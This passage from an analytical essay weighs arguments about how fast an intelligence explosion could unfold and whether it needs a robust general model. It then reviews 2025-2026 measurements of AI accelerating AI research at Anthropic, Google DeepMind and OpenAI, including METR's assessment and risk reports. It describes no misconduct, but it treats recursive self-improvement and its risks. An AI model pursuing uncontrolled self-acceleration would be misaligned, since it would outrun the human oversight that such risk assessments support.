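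An intelligence explosion doesn't need a sudden jump. AI Impacts accepts that a feedback loop could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it, even if each step were only slightly faster than the last. But it objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. Anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason, such as evidence that r is above 1.

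### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, gives a reason to expect slow progress after AGI as well as a gradual path to it. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the summary of his 2017 essay, which argues that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. The summary says that the environment is the bottleneck at present, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, not in our heads. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he therefore expects intelligence to grow along with civilisation and AI, but only at a linear pace.

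Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that big differences in cognitive ability tend to produce big differences in the power to change the environment. People who don't know how temperature depends on pressure can't predict what a machine that uses this relationship will do. The gap between a human and a chimpanzee is much larger than the gap between those people and the machine's designer. On this view, a smart enough system could remove many of the bottlenecks around it.

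Both points are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the field, as with Benthall's argument about outside data. Much of what civilisation contributes to mathematics or programming is written down, and AI systems have already trained on it. Chollet's argument is therefore a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI research than in medicine or manufacturing.

### Spare hardware and a missing idea

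Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the rise could be rapid even after a slow start. In his model, which Benthall criticised, the pace depends partly on how hard a system is to improve. Improvement could be very easy at the critical moment if a single missing idea had been holding back an otherwise ready system. Computing power would have accumulated in the meantime, so developers could immediately run the finished system very fast or run a huge number of copies.

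AI Impacts objects that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using as much as they could. Developers can copy any new program onto millions of machines, but this rarely causes a jump, because the new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the chance to make much better use of the hardware appears suddenly.

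AI companies could switch the hardware they already use to a new method. Alexander makes this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which he addresses to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new method. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have scaled up, they could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

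Alexander also estimates how long a new method might take to appear, using "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that the wait until the next advance will be about as long as the time since the last. If the last one came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, which gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. The rule uses only the age of the last advance, so it is poor evidence for any date. But it shows that someone can believe AGI requires a new idea without believing it is decades away.

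A long wait might even make the later rise steeper. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow rise is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. Hardware growth is one reason to agree. If available computing power doubled every year, developers who found an idea five years later could use 32 times as much computing power from the start.

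### General intelligence as a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis gives a theoretical reason to expect a missing piece. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, just as a set of rules for manipulating data either is Turing-complete (able to carry out any possible computation) or isn't. Even very simple rules can be Turing-complete. Ruthenis argues that people have a similar universal ability, because with pen and paper they can in principle understand anything that mathematics can describe. He thinks any agent that faces unfamiliar situations would need the same ability.

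The comparison is flawed because Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s would be Turing-complete if it had enough memory, but it would be far too slow to run a language model. A system could likewise become general in Ruthenis's sense and still think slowly or badly.

Ruthenis accepts that a system may need time to learn to use its intelligence, just as humans remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. He expects AI to do this much faster, because developers already train language models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need. The whole transition might therefore take only a few steps of one training run. Like Bostrom's, his argument for a fast rise depends on spare hardware.

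The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are another problem for Ruthenis, who also claims that systems without general intelligence are useless for intellectual progress. If the models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis lack general intelligence, that claim is false. If they have it, they crossed the threshold without, so far, the dramatic rise he predicted. He could still make the weaker claim that the threshold matters mainly for open-ended work that no computer can check.

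### A new learning method

Steven Byrnes makes a more detailed case for a very fast rise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, but that AI built with a different method, closer to how the brain learns, could do so soon after the method begins to work.

One of his premises is that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The human cortex consists of many similar repeating units, and our genome is too small to hold a very complicated design. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

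Byrnes's other main premise is that reaching human level takes most of the work. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, whereas AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, had to learn from scratch. Once it reached human level, it needed little extra work to become strongly superhuman. Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of research will be enough to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which closing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He estimates that the method will go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less.

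Self-improvement hardly matters in this account. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI could do excellent AI research, it would already be competent in every other field. He therefore agrees with much of premise 2, but he still expects the opposite of conclusion B.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that a simple idea would take only a short project to develop. An engineer could explain the core of a language model in a few dozen pages, but developers have spent years making such models work well. Evolution also proceeds by small changes, most of which must have been useful when they appeared. If the brain's method combines twenty innovations, developers who had found twelve might have a mediocre system, or one that needed a thousand times as much computing power as the finished version. People would probably notice such a system, and could start using it alongside language models.

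Byrnes challenges critics to name something that would let the new method impress people but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. One plausible answer is that the early version would be inefficient and could take a long time to improve. Another is that the AI would need new facts about the world. Byrnes's superintelligence could master an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency in a day of reading and experimenting with code. It couldn't learn the long-term effects of a new drug that way.

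### One missing ability

A thought experiment with invented numbers combines these arguments. Suppose every research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. An AI system does nine of the steps a hundred times as fast as a person. The tenth is noticing when an experiment measures the wrong thing, and the system is so bad at this that it needs ten days. It finishes a project in 10.09 days, about as long as a person takes, so anyone who looked only at its finished projects would think it was an average researcher.

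| Speed at the tenth step, compared with a person | Speed on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 1 time |
| 1 time | 9 times |
| 10 times | 53 times |
| 100 times | 100 times |

If developers supply the missing ability at full strength in one release, the average researcher immediately becomes a hundred times as fast. If the ability improves tenfold each year, the same rise takes three years, and if it only doubles each year, the rise takes ten. The time developers spent on the other nine abilities doesn't affect the speed of this rise, though they might have needed fifty years for those and one year for the last.

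People could make the change less abrupt by doing the tenth step themselves. A person and the system together would already be nine times as fast as a person alone. AI Impacts raises this objection to a similar argument, that self-driving cars may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use. Computers already help drivers navigate, so navigation won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. But drivers can't gain a computer's speed while still steering by hand.

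Even when people can fill the gap, their number limits how much work gets done. A laboratory with 1,000 people available for the tenth step can finish at most 1,000 projects a day. If the system learned to do that step, even at human speed, and the laboratory ran a million copies, it could finish about 900,000 a day. Duplicated effort and a shortage of computing power for experiments would make the real gain much smaller.

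A defender of conclusion B might reply that several abilities are missing and will arrive one at a time. This would spread out the early gains but not necessarily the last one. If people do five of the ten steps, a project goes twice as fast as without AI. As the system takes over four of those steps one by one, at its usual speed, the project goes 2.5, 3.3, 4.8 and then 9 times as fast. When it takes over the fifth, the speedup jumps from 9 to 100 times. The defender therefore has to show that the last missing ability will improve slowly, for example because a system can learn it only from rare or slow events.

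### Whether narrow systems could build the foundation

AI systems might become very good at AI research before AGI exists, and one of them could then discover how to build a robust general model. Premise 1 would still be true, because the eventual superintelligence would contain such a model. Premise 2 would be false if the explosion had begun before that discovery.

Alexander expects that if progress with language models stalled, laboratories would try the new methods that people have already proposed. If there were 1,000 proposals and an engineer needed six weeks to test each one fairly, one person would need about 115 years to test them all. Automated engineers could test them all at once if they had enough computing power.

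Byrnes predicts that language models will only assist in finding the new method, much as programming libraries do. He isn't sure he would care if they found it by themselves, because his main concern is what happens next. A Claude model has since found the core of a 3-SAT algorithm without human input, which no programming library could do. But this is limited evidence about new learning methods, because a proof is much easier to check than a claim that some method will lead to general intelligence.

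Byrnes expects the new method to need only about as much computing power as a gaming computer, so each test in an automated search would be very cheap to run. But if, as he also assumes, the method does nothing impressive until it is almost complete, researchers would learn little from a failed test about how close they were. If progress towards general ability is gradual instead, an automated search can follow small improvements all the way. Premise 3 therefore makes premise 2 harder to defend.

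### How much dependence lowers the probability

Conclusion A, that an explosion is less likely than people often fear, is about probability, not speed. The numbers below are illustrations rather than estimates.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that people build a robust general model before any explosion begins, and a 0.5 probability that an explosion follows if they do. This path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the probability of an explosion. Suppose also that if people don't build the model first, there is a 0.2 probability that narrow research systems start an explosion anyway. This path adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which includes cases in which the narrow systems go on to build the robust model themselves. The total probability of an explosion is then 0.38.

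If premise 2 is true, the narrow route is impossible, so the 0.08 becomes zero while the 0.30 stays the same. The next table repeats the calculation with other numbers but keeps the probability of the narrow route at 0.2.

| Probability of the robust model | Probability of an explosion if it exists | Total if premise 2 is false | Total if premise 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
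| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Premise 2 should hardly reassure someone who is almost certain that companies will build a robust general model, as the second row shows. To reach a low total, a sceptic has to argue that such a model is unlikely or that an explosion probably wouldn't follow it. Chollet's bottlenecks and the rarity of runaway feedback loops are arguments for the second claim, and they would be just as relevant if premise 2 were false.

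The probability of a robust model also depends on the time period. Someone might put it at 0.2 within five years and 0.9 within thirty. If premise 2 is true and the other number stays at 0.5, the probability of an explosion would rise from 0.10 to 0.45.

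## Acceleration measured in 2025 and 2026

Premise 2 rules out an intelligence explosion before a robust general model exists, but it allows smaller gains. The models of 2026 are not robustly general, since they make some of the same mistakes every time and design research evaluations that experts barely accept. If they have still sped up AI development, part of the feedback loop already works without the robust general model that the argument requires.

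METR measures speed-up against a company's earlier pace, while Anthropic's own estimates measure it against the pace its staff would manage today without AI. The results can differ a lot. If new ideas have become twice as hard to find and AI has made research twice as productive, progress continues at its earlier pace, so there is no speed-up by METR's measure but a twofold one by Anthropic's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

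METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

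The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results on many benchmarks into one capability score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
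| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate. This assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If points near the top are harder to gain, the true acceleration is larger.

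METR's figure is lower when it includes other developers, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case adding the rivals' models could distort the trend. The other companies may also just have sped up less.

Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Recent additions to that group of models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump without lasting acceleration.

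The index measures improvement on tasks with clear answers. It measures little of the judgment needed to choose a research question or notice that an experiment measures the wrong thing, and models performed much worse on METR's separate tests of judgment. A company could double its pace on the index without its models' judgment improving any faster.

### What caused the rise

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7. But METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the faster trend began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

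The most obvious rival explanation is computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Consistent with this, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). However, that figure covers only single training runs, not the experiments that come before them.

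People can also speed up progress by finding a better method. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. In the same few months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes. But an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, kept rising at its old rate. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Progress may therefore accelerate on some tasks but not others, even when a computer can check the answers to both.

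METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled how large the risk was.

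METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks supporting this finding. This is the most serious redaction for premise 2, because readers can't tell whether METR looked at research judgment, computing power for experiments or something else, or how much room it found in each.

### Anthropic's own estimates

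In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the best models.

The private version of the report put the acceleration closer to the threshold. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models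 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other Anthropic figures have risen much faster than this. The company asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. The second result matters more here because it shows that progress extends to loosely described problems. Still, even a vague request for code usually produces a program that somebody can run and test.

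### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This is a major change in how the company works, but its effect on the speed of R&D could be large or small.

If the total amount of work is fixed, AI does its 26 percent instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed, the work gets done 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The same calculation for March gives 1.01.

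The real gain could be lower than 1.35. If a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI adds 35 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, AI does 26 percent of all the tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. The gain could also be higher, because people use AI under closer supervision for much of the remaining 74 percent. The share measures how much people are willing to delegate, which helps show how many people the loop still needs. To turn it into a speed, we would need to know how long each task used to take and whether the new tasks were worth doing.

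Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines each of its engineers contributed per day had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies.

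Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by a factor of

8^0.5 = 2.83

Research also depends on computing power. On one estimate that Kwa cites, the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55, so the whole company would go

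2.83^0.55 = 1.77

times as fast. Eight has shrunk to less than two without anyone having written useless code. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is Kwa's rough central guess, the same two steps give 2.1 for a researcher and 1.5 for the company.

These figures are close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution, though they come from different data. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because modest changes to Kwa's assumptions would move the result from one end of METR's range to the other.

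Kwa's calculation also provides some evidence about the elasticity of substitution, which Tadepalli had to borrow from models of the whole economy. If the elasticity were zero, coding and the rest of the job would be strict bottlenecks for each other. Researchers who had spent half their day coding could then use at most twice as much code, even if writing it took no time, because they would gain only that half of the day for other work. An eightfold increase would therefore be impossible. At an elasticity of 0.5, an eightfold increase would require AI to make coding 23 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 17 percent of their time coding. Kwa considers anything more extreme implausible.

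If an elasticity of at least 0.5 also holds between people and AI across research as a whole, leaving a tenth of the work to people would cap output at 100 times the human level or more, instead of ten times. But the inference fails if researchers produce a lot of code that does little for their research. Kwa mentions this possibility and gives examples from METR, such as a program that draws diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

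Surveys of staff may be an unreliable way to measure speed. In a survey by METR (2026), people said AI tools had made them three times as fast at the median but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both estimates may be wrong. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become much better at estimating how long their work would have taken without them.

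### Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional computing power and organisational investment.

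This is some of the best evidence that bottlenecks matter. If writing code had been the main thing holding research back, a company that handed most of its coding to AI should have sped up noticeably.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements needn't conflict. AI may have become more useful during the weeks between them, or it may have kept progress steady when harder problems would otherwise have slowed it. An index that follows its old trend is consistent with both that second kind of help and no help at all. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no number to compare with the index.

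The difference from Anthropic may be real, since companies use different models, automate different tasks and have different shortages. It may also arise because each company tracks its progress with its own index. Either way, one company's figure of 1.9 does not measure the whole industry.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Capability indexes depend on which benchmarks go into them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a more basic measure, pretraining loss, and includes the company's record of it. Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow instructions or reason at length. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

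Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is calculated. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

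The next table converts the losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

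Small differences in loss can accompany very large differences in what a model can do, and no one can tell from the loss alone where the important changes will come.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time and found that the trend changed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

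This does not mean that AI progress became seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the loss before the bend was a poor guide to progress. The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. Nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Because the loss missed most of this earlier progress, it exaggerates any acceleration after the bend.

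Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same criticism that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

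The record has technical weaknesses too. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, so the record measures prediction in only one field, and the company acknowledges that it had little unseen text. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress around 2024 and make the later bend look sharper. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

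Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. A LessWrong comment, gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simpler history in which OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem, and around March 2026 released the results of two years of research in one model. OpenAI had more computing power than it had been using, so it could follow this with several larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, people did most of the work, and the curve bent because the benefits arrived all at once.

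OpenAI's chart would be more useful if it showed how much computing power each model used, which Raschka says he would like to see. Under ordinary scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by less than the last. If OpenAI used much more computing power in 2026, that would explain some of the steep fall. If it didn't, better algorithms or data must explain the fall, and the next question would be how much AI contributed to them.

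If the catch-up account is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could instead come in an avalanche as early as 2027. Anthropic's curve is a partial comparison, because a backlog at OpenAI can't explain Anthropic's results. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend, but a series of them would make gw's explanation insufficient.

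### Partial acceleration and premise 2

None of these measured speedups amounts to an intelligence explosion. The table shows how long five years of progress at the old pace would take if each speedup stayed constant.

| Pace compared with the old trend | Time for five old years of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 43 months |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic, main estimate) | 32 months |
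| 2.8 times (top of the 95 percent interval) | 21 months |
| 10 times | 6 months |

Premise 2 could therefore still be true as worded. But if METR is right about the cause, models without dependable judgment have made research at one company about 1.7 times as fast. AI can appreciably speed up its own development without a robust general model, and anyone who defends premise 2 has to explain why the speedup would stop short of an explosion.

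Anthropic made a similar omission in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but faulted the argument, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that AI took over the clearly specified tasks first, so progress will settle at perhaps two or three times its old rate until models develop better judgment. The steady trend at Google DeepMind and the small effect of an eightfold increase in code both fit this reply.

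The reply fails if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough, as in Tadepalli's model. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Finding out which view is right would require tracking the pace over time. A company whose pace stays at 1.9 has sped up once. If its pace rises to 2.5 and then 4 while its staff and computing power grow as before, each round of automation is making the next one come sooner.

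Such a rise may be hard to detect. Anthropic's concrete tests are saturating, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
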